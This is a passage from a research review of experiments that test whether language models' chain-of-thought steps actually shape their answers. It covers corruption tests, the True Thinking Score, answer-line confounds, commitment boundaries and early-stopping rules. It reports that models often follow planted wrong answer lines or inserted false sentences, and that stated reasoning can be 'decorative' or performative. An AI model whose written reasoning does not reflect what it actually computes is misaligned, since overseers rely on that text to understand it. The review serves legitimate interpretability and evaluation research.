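The 0% is suspicious too, because guessing among four types of bracket would get about a quarter of the answers right. Gemma may have put its answers in a form that the scoring didn't recognise, such as a few words before the bracket. If so, there might be no gap to explain.

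### What the earlier steps already supply

The most serious problem with the design, which Ye and colleagues concede, is that the true steps before an error may already be enough to reach the answer. This problem is worst for late steps.

Suppose the chain for the egg problem has a third step, "Check: 9 + 9 = 18". To test step 1, Ye and colleagues would show the model only a false step 1. To test the check, they would show it two true steps and then a false check, such as "9 + 9 = 19". The model can take 18 from step 2, so its margin may barely change. A small change could mean that the model ignores checks, or that it didn't need this one. Later errors always follow more true steps, so NLDD could fall towards the end of the chain even in a model that uses every step when it has to.

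The position of the error can also have the opposite effect. If the last calculation becomes "9 × 2 = 20", the model reads a wrong final result just before it answers, so the margin may fall sharply. This is related to the problem with answer lines that Garcia identified. A late peak in NLDD might therefore show where the chain states its result rather than where the most important reasoning happens.

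Even a control that makes the same cut after the true step wouldn't show whether the model would use that step if the earlier steps were less helpful.

Ye and colleagues suggest replacing a step while keeping the rest of the chain. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports such an experiment on 1,733 chains. It replaces the tokens of one step with the same number of tokens from a chain for another problem. Replacing a step that a detector had flagged as coming after the model settled on its answer lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Replacing a nearby step instead lowered it by 2 points. The exception was PrOntoQA, where replacing flagged steps lowered accuracy by 8.8 points. This fits the two PrOntoQA horizons that Ye and colleagues put at the last step, which also suggest that late steps can matter on that task.

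But when the rest of the chain is kept, the model can get the same information from another step. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* deleted single steps or replaced them with filler text, paraphrases or activations averaged over other chains, and these changes mostly had no effect. So a step also has to be tested with the steps around it weakened.

### The True Thinking Score

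Zhao and colleagues do this with their True Thinking Score (TTS), which combines a step's effects with the earlier steps intact and with errors in them. They add the words "The final result is" straight after the step and measure the model's confidence in y*, the answer it gives after its full chain:

N = P(y* | earlier steps intact, true step) − P(y* | earlier steps intact, false step)

F = P(y* | earlier steps altered, true step) − P(y* | earlier steps altered, false step)

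TTS = (|N| + |F|) / 2

N shows whether the model needs the step when the earlier ones are sound. F shows whether the step can lead the model to y* when they are not. Suppose the model's confidence in 18 on the egg problem is as follows:

| | Step 2 true | Step 2 false | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 intact | 0.98 | 0.94 | N = 0.04 |
| Step 1 altered | 0.80 | 0.10 | F = 0.70 |

The TTS of step 2 is then (0.04 + 0.70)/2 = 0.37. Step 2 has little effect when step 1 is intact, but altering step 1 shows that the model can use step 2. All four versions omit the text after step 2, so its absence can't explain the difference between the results for the true step and the false one. Because the score uses absolute values, a step can score highly by misleading the model as well as by helping it.

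Zhao and colleagues make a step false by raising or lowering its numbers by a random amount from 1 to 3. If the step contains no numbers, they delete it. When they alter the earlier steps, they change only the numbers, so anything stated in words stays the same.

They tested eleven models, with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters, mainly on mathematics. Steps with a TTS of 0.005 or less count as "decorative". On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, though some were checks.

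A few steps had very large effects. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, the mean TTS on problems from AIME, a harder competition, was about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3, and 2.3% above 0.7. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern on everyday questions, where GPT-5 wrote the false versions of the steps.

They then tested whether the low-scoring steps were expendable. With Nemotron3-Super-120B on MATH, deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. They also trained a smaller model, Nemotron3-Nano-30B, on 300 chains with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. Its accuracy on new MATH problems stayed at 88%, while its average chain shrank by a third, from 732 tokens to 488. The abstract gives the reduction as 66%, which is about the share of tokens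 that remained.

Changing the model's activations provides some evidence that the scores reflect how it processes a step. Zhao and colleagues took the difference between the average activations on high-scoring steps and on steps with a score of zero. In cases where the model had answered correctly despite a false step, they added this difference to its activations on that step. In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, this made up to 55% of the answers wrong on another set of competition problems, compared with 4% for a random change of the same size. The effect was smaller in a Llama model, at 18%. In a similar test on MATH, a direction based on N alone changed 10% of answers, and one based on both N and F changed 38%, so testing steps with errors in the earlier ones seems to add useful information.

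But a low TTS does not always mean that the model would ignore the step. One of the paper's examples of a decorative check comes from a problem whose answer is cot x. Making the check false changed the model's confidence by less than one part in a hundred billion, even with errors in the earlier steps. Those errors were made by altering numbers, and the earlier steps end with "= cot x", which contains none. The answer was still in the text, so the model could copy it without the check.

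Zhao and colleagues find no point after which steps stop mattering. High- and low-scoring steps are mixed throughout the chain, and later steps score higher on average. This is hard to reconcile with a general horizon at 70–85%, but part of the rise may come from forcing the model to answer right after each step. In a ten-step problem, the model may have almost no confidence in the eventual answer after step 1, whether that step is true or false. Step 1 would then have a TTS near zero even if the other nine steps built on it.

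## The same problems with and without a final answer line

The final answer line could account for much of the effect that corruption tests find late in a chain. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia measures the line's contribution by running these tests on the same problems with and without it.

### Making each third of the chain false

Ye and colleagues, who cut the chain after the error, report NLDD values near zero late in GSM8K chains. Garcia instead gives the model a finished chain and asks for the answer. In each run, Garcia puts wrong arithmetic or logic in one third of the chain and leaves the rest unchanged. The score for each third is the change in accuracy from the unaltered chain. Another run gives the model only the question. Garcia then replaces the answer line with a sentence that contains no number and repeats the test.

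The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and problems | Answer line | Chain unaltered | First third false | Middle third false | Last third false | No chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B, GSM8K | Yes | 97 | 98 | 97 | 21 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B, GSM8K | No | 96 | 94 | 90 | 92 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, MATH | Yes | 69 | 72 | 66 | 6 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, MATH | No | 54 | 56 | 39 | 51 | 1 |
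| Phi-3-mini, synthetic | No | 80 | 3 | 72 | 70 | 23 |

On Qwen 2.5-3B, making the last third of the reasoning false lowers accuracy by 76 points with the answer line and by 4 points without it. Without the line, the middle third matters most, though only by 6 points. The 4-point figure comes from 300 problems. The 76-point figure appears to come from 100, although Garcia elsewhere describes 300 matched pairs. Removing the line also shrinks the loss from 63 points to 3 on MATH, and from 17 to 2 for Qwen 2.5-14B on GSM8K.

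The synthetic chains give the opposite result. Their opening steps assign values from the problem to letters ("Let A = ..."), and their endings do not restate the answer. Corrupting the first third reduces Phi-3-mini's accuracy from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the last third lowers it by 10 points, which could be chance with only 60 problems. Qwen 2.5-3B is also most sensitive to the first third, but it solves so few of these problems (18% with the chain and 8% without) that its result means little.

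Garcia concludes that corruption tests find where the answer text is, not where the computation happens. That conclusion fits the GSM8K and MATH results better than the synthetic ones, because a synthetic chain opens with the inputs to the calculation, not the answer. If changing those inputs makes nearly every answer wrong, the model is using the steps. The synthetic results are therefore evidence that reasoning steps can matter a great deal when there is no answer line to copy.

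### What the 4-point loss leaves open

The test may have corrupted few late calculations, so the 4-point loss is weak evidence that they hardly matter. The placeholder that replaced the answer line was apparently "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." On Qwen 2.5-7B, corrupting the last third of such chains raised accuracy, which Garcia explains by saying that the corruption removed this unhelpful placeholder. If so, the placeholder must be in the last third. In the egg problem, the two calculations would make up the first two thirds and the placeholder the last, so corrupting the last third would leave "9 × 2 = 18" intact.

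Garcia also lets the models write up to 640 tokens, so after the line "Let me verify this computation", a model could redo a false sum before answering. The comparison is good evidence that the answer line caused most of the 76-point loss, but weak evidence about the effect of the calculations before it.

Garcia is the paper's only author and most of the runs use 60 to 500 problems, so an independent test is useful. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) had newer models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families read finished chains and then answer 1,500 questions from each of three multiple-choice sets. For one pairing of models, they deleted every sentence that declared an answer. This made no detectable difference to accuracy on professional and medical exam questions, and lowered it by about half a point on logic questions. When they cut increasing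 amounts of text from the end of the chains, accuracy fell almost in a straight line, with no sudden drop when the conclusion was removed.

These results don't contradict Garcia's, because deleting an answer line doesn't give the model a wrong answer to copy. But Garcia also found that deleting the last step lowered Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy from 82% to 35% on 150 commonsense problems. The answers to those problems are words or phrases such as "grateful", and they may not have appeared in the earlier steps.

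Wang and Wei also shuffled the sentences of each chain. In one pairing, accuracy on the professional exam questions was 84.2% with the original order and 83.5% with a random order, compared with 49.9% without a chain. The pattern was similar on competition mathematics. When a model reads a finished chain, the order of the steps seems to matter much less than their content. A horizon measured on finished chains may therefore depend more on what the chains state at that point than on how far the model reads before it stops using the text.

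### Crossing the reasoning with the answer line

Garcia next varied the reasoning and the answer line separately, with 300 problems per condition for Qwen 2.5-3B and 150 for Qwen3-8B.

| Reasoning | Answer line | Qwen 2.5-3B correct (%) | Qwen3-8B correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 100 | 100 |
| False | True | 95 | 99 |
| True | False | 40 | 35 |
| False | False | 2 | 5 |

When a chain has false reasoning but a true answer line, the model almost always answers correctly. On the egg problem, a model could read that Janet sells 8 eggs and earns $16, then read "The answer is 18" and answer 18. A test that corrupts the reasoning steps but not the answer line would therefore show that the steps have almost no effect.

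The bottom half of the table shows that the reasoning does have an effect. When the answer line is false, true reasoning raises accuracy from 2% to 40% in the smaller model and from 5% to 35% in the larger one. Garcia had predicted that these two conditions would have about equal accuracy if the answer text dominated. Garcia still describes the answer text as primary at both sizes, which is fair as a comparison of the two effects, because changing the line moves accuracy by 60 to 94 points and changing the reasoning moves it by 1 to 38. But the effect of the reasoning depends on the line. When the line is true, the steps are hardly needed, so the small loss in that condition can't show whether the model would otherwise use them. The same difficulty led Zhao and colleagues to test each step with errors in the steps around it.

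### Correct reasoning with a wrong stated answer

Garcia's conflicting-answer test also pairs true reasoning with a false answer line, and it covers more models. For the egg problem, the model would be given "9 × 2 = 18" followed by "The answer is 20". It could follow the steps and answer 18, or follow the line and answer 20. Garcia used two sets of chains, one with an ordinary answer line and one with a "strong suffix" (Garcia's term).

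| Model | Ending | Problems | Correct (%) | Followed the wrong line (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | Strong | 500 | 28 | 63 |
| Phi-3-mini | Strong | 200 | 0 | 47 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Strong | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | Strong | 500 | 2 | 98 |
| Qwen3-8B | Strong | 100 | 27 | 73 |
| Qwen3-14B | Strong | 200 | 52 | 48 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Ordinary | 100 | 41 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | Ordinary | 100 | 2 | 98 |
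| Phi-4 (14B) | Ordinary | 100 | 39 | 30 |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | Ordinary | 100 | 93 | 6 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Ordinary | 100 | 94 | 1 |

Garcia summarizes the effect of size as a fall from 100% at 7 billion parameters to 30% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion, but that sequence mixes two endings and two model families. A cleaner comparison is within Qwen 2.5 with the ordinary ending, where the rate falls from 59% to 6% to 1%. In the Qwen3 family, it falls from 73% to 48% between 8 and 14 billion parameters. So the rate falls with size, but the size at which a model starts to resist a wrong answer line varies a lot between families.

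The largest model could answer 30% of the problems from the question alone, which might have kept it from following a wrong final answer line. Garcia therefore separately checked the 70 problems it could not answer without the steps. The model followed the wrong line on only one of them, so it must have been using the steps.

#### Minus signs and scoring

Qwen 2.5-7B and Mistral-7B often put a minus sign before an otherwise correct number, writing −260 for 260. Garcia reports a strict score, which counts such answers as wrong, and a corrected score, which ignores the sign. The table uses the corrected score for both models. Under strict scoring, Qwen follows the wrong line 30% of the time instead of 100%, and Mistral 95% instead of 98%. The share of correct answers in the conflicting-answer test is the more reliable result because it is the same under both scores, at 0% for Qwen and 2% for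 Mistral.

The choice matters more for Garcia's claim that many of Qwen 2.5-7B's answers depended on the answer line. Accuracy on unaltered chains fell from 61% to 27% when Garcia replaced that line with a neutral sentence. But in the run used for the conflicting-answer test, accuracy without the line was 32% under strict scoring and 99% when signs were ignored, because 134 of the 136 errors were the right number with the wrong sign. The same scoring problem probably explains most of the apparent drop to 27%. If so, Qwen 2.5-7B follows a wrong answer line even though it can nearly always get the answer from the steps.

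#### Is it size or training?

A separate experiment shows that a model with 32 billion parameters can still give a wrong answer planted in its reasoning. In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) added an unsupported wrong conclusion to the end of long reasoning drafts and asked six reasoning models for the answer. The table shows how often three of them gave the planted answer when they had to reply at once. The questions came from GPQA, which tests graduate-level science, and from the global-facts part of MMLU.

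| Model | GPQA (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 77 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 40 | 71 |
| QwQ-32B | 12 | 13 |

The two larger models share a 32-billion-parameter base, Qwen 2.5-32B, so the difference between them must come from training. Developers trained the first to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output and trained QwQ-32B with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Letting the first model explain itself before answering reduced its rate on GPQA from 40% to 17%, but its rate on MMLU stayed at 74%.

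The questions may also explain part of the gap between these rates and Garcia's 1%. A 32-billion-parameter model can check grade-school arithmetic against the steps, but it may be unable to check a fact about Tunisia and might reasonably rely on a draft that ends with a definite conclusion.

#### Why a model would follow the line

Garcia considers three explanations. Models may have learned from instruction training to treat a closing statement as authoritative, they may be completing a familiar format, or they may give extra weight to the most recent answer. Instruction training is unlikely to be the main cause, because the base version of Qwen 2.5-7B, which had none, followed the wrong line 90% of the time, compared with 59% for the instruction-trained version. A base model predicts how a text will continue, and a text containing "The answer is 20" rarely gives a different answer afterward.

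The position of the wrong answer clearly matters. When Garcia moved it to a header before the question, Qwen 2.5-7B followed it 2% of the time, compared with 59% when it came at the end of the chain. Garcia also tried to show that the content of the last line matters, not just its position, by ending the chain with a sentence that stated no answer. None of the 100 replies then matched the wrong answer, but this adds little because the model had not read a wrong answer.

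This behaviour need not be a failure of reasoning. A person who reads a worked solution ending in "The answer is 20" and is then asked "What is the answer?" might think the question is about what the solution concluded.

### Writing a chain and reading a finished one

In all these tests, the model reads a chain that already exists. Garcia argues that models behave differently while they write one. To test this, Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B and 7B each write chains for 200 GSM8K problems, and stopped them after each step to force an answer.

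| | Question only | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Full chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B correct (%) | 1.5 | 2 | 14 | 27 | 24 | 56 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B correct (%) | 1.5 | 2 | 8 | 14 | 16 | 49 |

Garcia measures early commitment as the share of eventually correct answers that the model could already give after its first step. This share is 3.5% for the smaller model and 4.1% for the larger. Garcia concludes that the models work towards the answer as they write, and rely on the answer line only when they read a completed chain.

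The evidence supports the first half of this for these models and problems, with some reservations. The early-commitment figures amount to about four problems for each model, and their confidence intervals extend to 9% and 10%. More worryingly, the models performed far below their usual level. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives GSM8K accuracies of 86.7% and 91.6% for the same two models, compared with Garcia's 56% and 49%. Something in the prompts, the token limit or the scoring must account for the difference, and it could also have lowered the scores after each step.

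The measure also covers only the first step. A model that settled on its answer after step 3 of a six-step chain would show no early commitment, even though half the chain would come after that point. A model with low early commitment could therefore still have a reasoning horizon anywhere later in the chain.

In a related test, Garcia gave Qwen 2.5 models longer and longer portions of a correct chain. Accuracy rose from 2% with no steps to 27% with two, 77% with four, and 99% with the complete chain. The early steps clearly supply useful information. But the complete chain includes the answer line, so the final rise may come as much from copying the answer as from reasoning.

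To test whether a model treats its own chains differently from those supplied by an experimenter, Garcia took 147 correct chains that Qwen 2.5-3B had written and gave them wrong answer lines. The model followed the wrong line 69% of the time, about as often as it did with supplied chains. It therefore tends to follow the answer line even after its own reasoning, at least when the experimenter presents that reasoning to it as finished text.

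In ordinary use, the model writes the answer line itself, and that line is often the answer the user receives. If a model repeats an answer line it has read, that doesn't show which steps led it to write the line. Tests of finished chains that keep the answer line are therefore poorly suited to finding a reasoning horizon, even if every measurement is accurate.

### Three controls for corruption tests

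Garcia proposes that any study of this kind should do three things before drawing conclusions about which steps matter:

- Measure accuracy on the question alone, and continue only if the chain improves it by a statistically significant amount.
- Describe the format of the chains, including where they state the final answer.
- Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all three results.

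If the chains end with an answer line, Garcia would also repeat the test without it and see whether the most sensitive position moves.

The first control requires only an average gain, which is a fairly weak requirement. Qwen 2.5-32B meets it easily, yet answers 30 of 100 problems without help, and we could learn nothing about the chain from its robustness on those 30. Removing such problems one by one, as Garcia did for that model in the conflicting-answer test, is safer than checking the average.

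A chain can state its answer long before the last line, so describing its format requires finding where the answer first appears. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) does this in two ways. For AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers, a program finds the first place where the correct number appears by itself. For multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, a language model looks for the first complete statement of the correct answer, and the researchers checked 50 examples from each set by hand. The number search could produce false matches when an intermediate result equals the answer, but it would show whether a supposed horizon falls just after the first mention of the result.

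Corrupting every position tests the whole chain, instead of testing only the end and assuming that the rest matters less. It doesn't account for chains that repeat the same information in several places.

Garcia applies the controls to what the paper describes as the GSM8K protocol of Lanham and colleagues, but GSM8K was not among the eight tasks Lanham and colleagues used. The rerun also provides little evidence about their added-mistakes test, in which the model wrote a new answer line itself. The answer line is a greater concern for their early-answering test. Their printed sample chain ends "The correct answer is choice (D)", and in chains like this only the last cut keeps the stated answer. Some of the late rise in their curves could come from that sentence.

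It is unclear how much the controls matter for larger models. Garcia tested open models of up to 32 billion parameters and finds that the effect of the answer line almost disappears at that size. The 32-billion-parameter model rarely followed a wrong answer line, which supports this, but the comparison of formats doesn't, because it has no result for that model on chains with the line. Qwen3-8B is another exception, at a much smaller size. In its thinking mode, where it reasons afresh before replying, corrupting the last third of the chain did not lower its score with the answer line and lowered it by 2.7 points without the line. Garcia counts this as support for the confound, but the confound would produce a larger drop with the line, not without it.

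## The sentence at which a reasoning model's answer settles

Garcia forced an answer after each step of short chains. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, do the same with reasoning models, which are trained to write a long block of reasoning before they reply. They look for the commitment boundary, i*, the sentence that raises confidence in the forced answer the most. On average it falls nearer the middle of the chain than the end. They conclude that later sentences have little or no influence on the answer, but their results show that those sentences can still change it.

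### Cutting the chain after every sentence

Scalena and colleagues start with a complete chain of n sentences. For each i from 0 to n, they keep the first i sentences, add the marker that closes the reasoning block, and write "Therefore, the final answer is" followed by the opening of a box. They compare the answer the model puts in the box with the one it gives after the full chain, whether or not that one is correct. The method therefore finds when the answer settles, which may not be when the model reaches the correct one.

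Their confidence score after sentence i is the probability of the most likely next token:

p_i = max P(next token | question, first i sentences, request for an answer)

The boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in this score:

i* = the sentence i ≥ 1 with the highest p_i − p_(i−1)

They also set a threshold halfway between the confidence with no reasoning and the confidence with all of it:

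τ = p_0 + ½ (p_n − p_0)

If p_i is at or below τ, the model has no guess yet. Above τ, it has a final guess if the forced answer matches the full-chain answer, and a "mid-guess" if it doesn't.

These invented figures for the egg problem show how the method works:

| Last sentence kept | Forced answer | Confidence | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 0.20 | |
| 1. Janet starts with 16 eggs. | 32 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
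| 2. She eats 3, leaving 13. | 26 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 3. She bakes with 4, leaving 9. | 18 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| 4. 9 × 2 = 18. | 18 | 0.98 | 0.08 |
| 5. Wait, does she sell them all? Yes. | 18 | 0.96 | −0.02 |
| 6. So she makes $18. | 18 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The threshold is 0.60 and the boundary is sentence 3, so half the sentences come after it.

The definition of confidence can place the boundary at a wrong guess. If the model were 85% confident in 26 after sentence 2, the largest rise would be there, and the boundary would mark a guess that the model soon drops. In an appendix, Scalena and colleagues instead treat p_i as the probability of the first token of the final answer. That avoids the problem, but a confident wrong guess would then usually get a low score, so there would be almost no mid-guesses to report. The difference may not matter much in practice, because in their test of gpt-oss-20b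 on AIME problems, every chain they kept gave its final answer when they cut it at the boundary.

They discard a chain if the model answers correctly with no reasoning, or if the reasoning raises confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They also discard chains where another forced answer starts with the same token as the final one, as 420 and 49 can. This last rule removes about 9% of chains overall, but 51 of Gemma's 90 chains on AIME. Because questions the model can answer without reasoning are left out, answers probably settle earlier across all questions than the reported figures suggest.

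### Where the boundary falls

Scalena and colleagues tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 4 26B on MATH-500 (a 500-problem subset of MATH), AIME 2025, logic puzzles and graduate-level science questions. For gpt-oss on MATH-500, confidence is mostly near either its starting level or its final level. Across 3,119 chains, the largest rise in confidence within a chain is typically 4.6 times the second largest.

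This suggests a sudden change, but measuring confidence as a probability exaggerates how sudden it is. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and three sentences each raise the answer margin by 4, taking it from −6 to −2, 2 and then 6. The probability of the eventual answer goes from 0.2% to 12%, 88% and 99.8%, so the second sentence raises it 6.5 times as much as either of the others. A ratio of 4.6 is therefore good evidence that the answer settles within a few sentences, but weaker evidence that one sentence settles it.

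The boundary's position depends heavily on the model. Gemma reaches it after 13–23% of its reasoning tokens, depending on the dataset, and gpt-oss after 43–68%. Scalena and colleagues find that the model family matters more than the task, whereas Boppana and colleagues emphasise the question's difficulty.

A model's answer often changes before the boundary. In gpt-oss on MATH-500, chains with at least one intermediate guess average 688 tokens, compared with 306 for chains that go straight to the final answer. Separate chains for the same problem tend to pass through the same wrong guesses. The wording gives little sign of when the answer stops changing, because sentences starting with "wait" or "but" are about as common after the boundary as before it.

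*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports that in five other reasoning models, 41–52% of the reasoning tokens come after the first step at which the forced answer matches the final one. But as with the shortest sufficient prefix, the model may later move away from that answer and then return to it.

A stricter definition of "settled" can put the settling point much later. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) counts a model as committed only once its forced answer is correct and stays correct at every later cut. On arithmetic problems, this point is usually near the end of the chain. How much of a chain comes after the answer settles therefore depends partly on whether "settled" means a first match, a large rise in confidence or an answer that never changes again.

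#### Stopping at the boundary

Finding i* requires a finished chain and a forced answer after every sentence, which is too slow for everyday use. Scalena and colleagues therefore trained a probe, using only MATH-500 chains, to recognise a final guess from the model's activations. They stop the reasoning when the probe detects one twice in a row.

| Model | Stopped before i*, MATH-500 (%) | Never stopped, MATH-500 (%) | Tokens saved, MATH-500 (%) | Tokens saved, other datasets (%) |
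|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6 | 0 | 35 | 6–35 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2 | 0 | 48 | 13–55 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 16 | 25 | 55 | 40–44 |

The abstract describes savings of up to 55% with "negligible impact" on performance, but the results for gpt-oss are less favourable. On MATH-500, stopping at the first signal saves 39% of tokens but keeps only 89% of the model's full accuracy. Waiting for five signals in a row saves 26% and keeps 98%. On the logic puzzles, stopping early lowers accuracy from 97% to 86% and saves only 6% of tokens.

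These losses show that a boundary that is easy to find in a finished chain can be hard to recognise while the model is still reasoning. Because the probe sometimes stops a chain before the boundary, the losses don't prove that the text after it matters.

### Can later sentences still change the answer?

A false sentence after i* might still change the final answer, even if the sentences up to i* are enough to reach it. Scalena and colleagues test this with gpt-oss on AIME 2025 by changing a share of the numbers in the text by 1 to 5, a method they adapt from Zhao and colleagues.

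One condition changes only numbers after the boundary and keeps the whole chain. The other changes only numbers up to the boundary and removes everything after it. The table shows how often the model still gives its original answer.

| Share of numbers changed | Changed after i*, whole chain kept (%) | Changed up to i*, later text removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 95 | 61 |
| 50% | 72 | 27 |

Changing half of the later numbers changes the answer in 28% of runs, so the later text can affect the answer, at least when it contains many errors. If the later text had no influence, the middle column would be 100% in both rows.

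The comparison between the columns is also uneven. The model can still read all the correct reasoning that led to its answer when the errors come after the boundary, but it has no correct version when they come before it, because the later text is gone. A fairer test would keep the whole chain in both conditions. If the model then used the text after the boundary to recover from errors before it, that would show the later text is useful.

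Some of the 28% may come from changes to the stated answer, since the later part of a chain often repeats the result and changing numbers at random will sometimes change it too. Suppose the later text states the answer twice, and the model goes wrong only if both statements are changed. Changing 20% of the numbers would then cause an error 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and changing 50% would cause one 25% of the time, close to the observed rates of 5% and 28%. The match could be a coincidence. Leaving the stated answers alone and changing only the other numbers would test this explanation.

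A single false sentence can have a larger effect. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, took 90 points in the reasoning of a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model at which it already answered correctly when forced to reply. At each point, they inserted a sentence that began "Wait, I made an error earlier" and gave a wrong answer. When they forced a reply immediately afterwards, the model gave the correct answer only 32% of the time and the planted answer 64% of the time. When they let it continue reasoning, its final answer was correct 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as without the false sentence.

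So a false sentence added after the model has the right answer can make the forced answer wrong, and further reasoning can correct it. The experimenters wrote the false sentence, and a model may seldom write one like it unprompted. But the result is direct evidence that reasoning after a model has found an answer can correct a later mistake.

Scalena and colleagues base their stronger claim partly on the fact that confidence stays above τ after the boundary in every chain. Confidence could still fall a lot under this condition. In the egg example, it could drop from 0.90 to 0.61 and still be above τ. They caution that the later text might have uses they did not measure, such as helping with follow-up questions.

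### Checks that usually change nothing

Suppose a model reaches an answer halfway through each of 100 chains and uses the rest to check it. The check leaves the answer unchanged in 95 chains and replaces a wrong answer with the right one in the other 5. Checking therefore raises accuracy by 5 percentage points, although the second half would look useless to anyone who examined only one of the 95. The model can't limit checking to the chains with errors, because those can't be identified beforehand.

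The definition of the boundary tends to hide these 5 chains. If a check finds a mistake and makes the model confident in a new answer, the largest rise in confidence in the final answer may well come at that check. The check would then count as the boundary or as part of the reasoning before it. As a result, the text after i* will consist mostly of checks that found nothing.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* has a similar problem. It reports that the answer never changed during any of the late steps its detector flagged in 314 chains. But the detector flags steps where confidence in the answer barely moves, so it would be unlikely to flag a check that corrected the answer.

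#### What another check is worth

Zhou and colleagues turn the decision to continue into a comparison. Let π be the probability that the forced answer is correct now, and Φ the probability that the final answer will be correct if the model carries on. If K is the expected extra cost and λ is the price of each unit of cost, then:

value of continuing = Φ − π − λK

With π = 0.90 and Φ = 0.95, continuing raises expected accuracy by 0.05. If using the extra tokens is as bad as losing 0.02 of accuracy, the model should continue, for a net gain of 0.03. If it is as bad as losing 0.10, the model should stop, even though checking would make its answers more accurate. The same check might be worthwhile for a medical dose but not for a quiz question.

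Checks can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one, so the number of changed answers doesn't measure the gain in accuracy. If 3 of the 5 changes corrected an answer and 2 made a correct answer wrong, accuracy would rise by only 1 point. Scalena and colleagues can't distinguish the two kinds of change, because they compare each forced answer with the model's final answer, which may be wrong.

*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3,427 chains from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, using a language model to find every place where a chain produced a candidate answer. More than 90% of the passages between one candidate and the next left the answer unchanged, and mostly under 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate still raised final accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points, depending on the model, and used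 16.8–47.8% of the tokens.

That is a real benefit, but it takes many tokens. The models also seem to allocate those tokens poorly, because they checked more on easy problems than on hard ones. When Kang and colleagues stopped chains early, they used 24.5% fewer tokens and lost up to 2.9% in accuracy.

Checking steps during the reasoning may be more useful than checking a finished solution. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) counts about 19 checks per chain in which the model looks for an error in a recent step, compared with 6 in which it reviews a complete answer. The checks of recent steps often correct mistakes before the model reaches its answer, while the reviews mostly repeat the original answer, whether it was right or wrong. This fits the finding that most changes to the answer come before the commitment boundary.

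#### Does continuing spoil correct answers?

Zhou and colleagues measured how much accuracy the 1.5-billion-parameter model loses when it keeps reasoning after reaching a correct answer. They found 379 places in its reasoning where the forced answer was correct, and generated four new continuations from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average. In 348 cases, all four continuations kept the correct answer, so the entire loss came from the other 31.

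This experiment started from correct answers, so it could show only harm, not improvement. To look for benefits too, Zhou and colleagues followed chains that were still running between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. The accuracy of these chains' forced answers rose by 8.5 points in the 1.5-billion-parameter model and by 20 points in a 7-billion-parameter one. Much of that gain probably came from chains that had not yet found an answer, so it doesn't measure how much checking adds.

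Even a perfect rule, given the correct answer and able to stop each chain at its best point, would have raised the smaller model's score by only 1.8 points and the larger model's by 2.5, while using 39% fewer tokens. For these models, continuing past that point mostly adds unneeded text and spoils few answers.

Practical stopping rules do much worse than the perfect one. Min and colleagues tried stopping as soon as the model was more than 95% confident in its forced answer. That answer was wrong 44% of the time, and 42% of the chains stopped on a wrong answer would have reached the right one if allowed to continue. This means about 19 stops in 100 would have replaced a correct final answer with a wrong one. Waiting for three identical forced answers in a row was worse, with 64% wrong, because a model can repeat the same mistake for several steps while it is still reasoning.

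Min and colleagues' system stops only if the latest step repeats earlier reasoning and the forced answer is both confident and stable, with a fallback for chains that keep looping. It uses 26% fewer tokens on average while preserving accuracy. This is much less than the 41–52% of tokens that come after the first match, which suggests that much of the late text can be identified as redundant only once the chain is complete.

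### When a forced stop doesn't stop the reasoning

All of these tests assume that a model stops reasoning when an experimenter closes its reasoning block. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, show that the model sometimes keeps reasoning in the space meant for the answer, then writes a second end-of-thinking marker and replies. They tested two published methods of stopping early. DEER stops when confidence in a trial answer is high enough, and DynaSoR stops when trial answers taken at regular intervals agree. The table shows how often a second marker appeared, averaged over five sets of problems.

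| Model | DEER (%) | DynaSoR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 16.3 | 28.4 |
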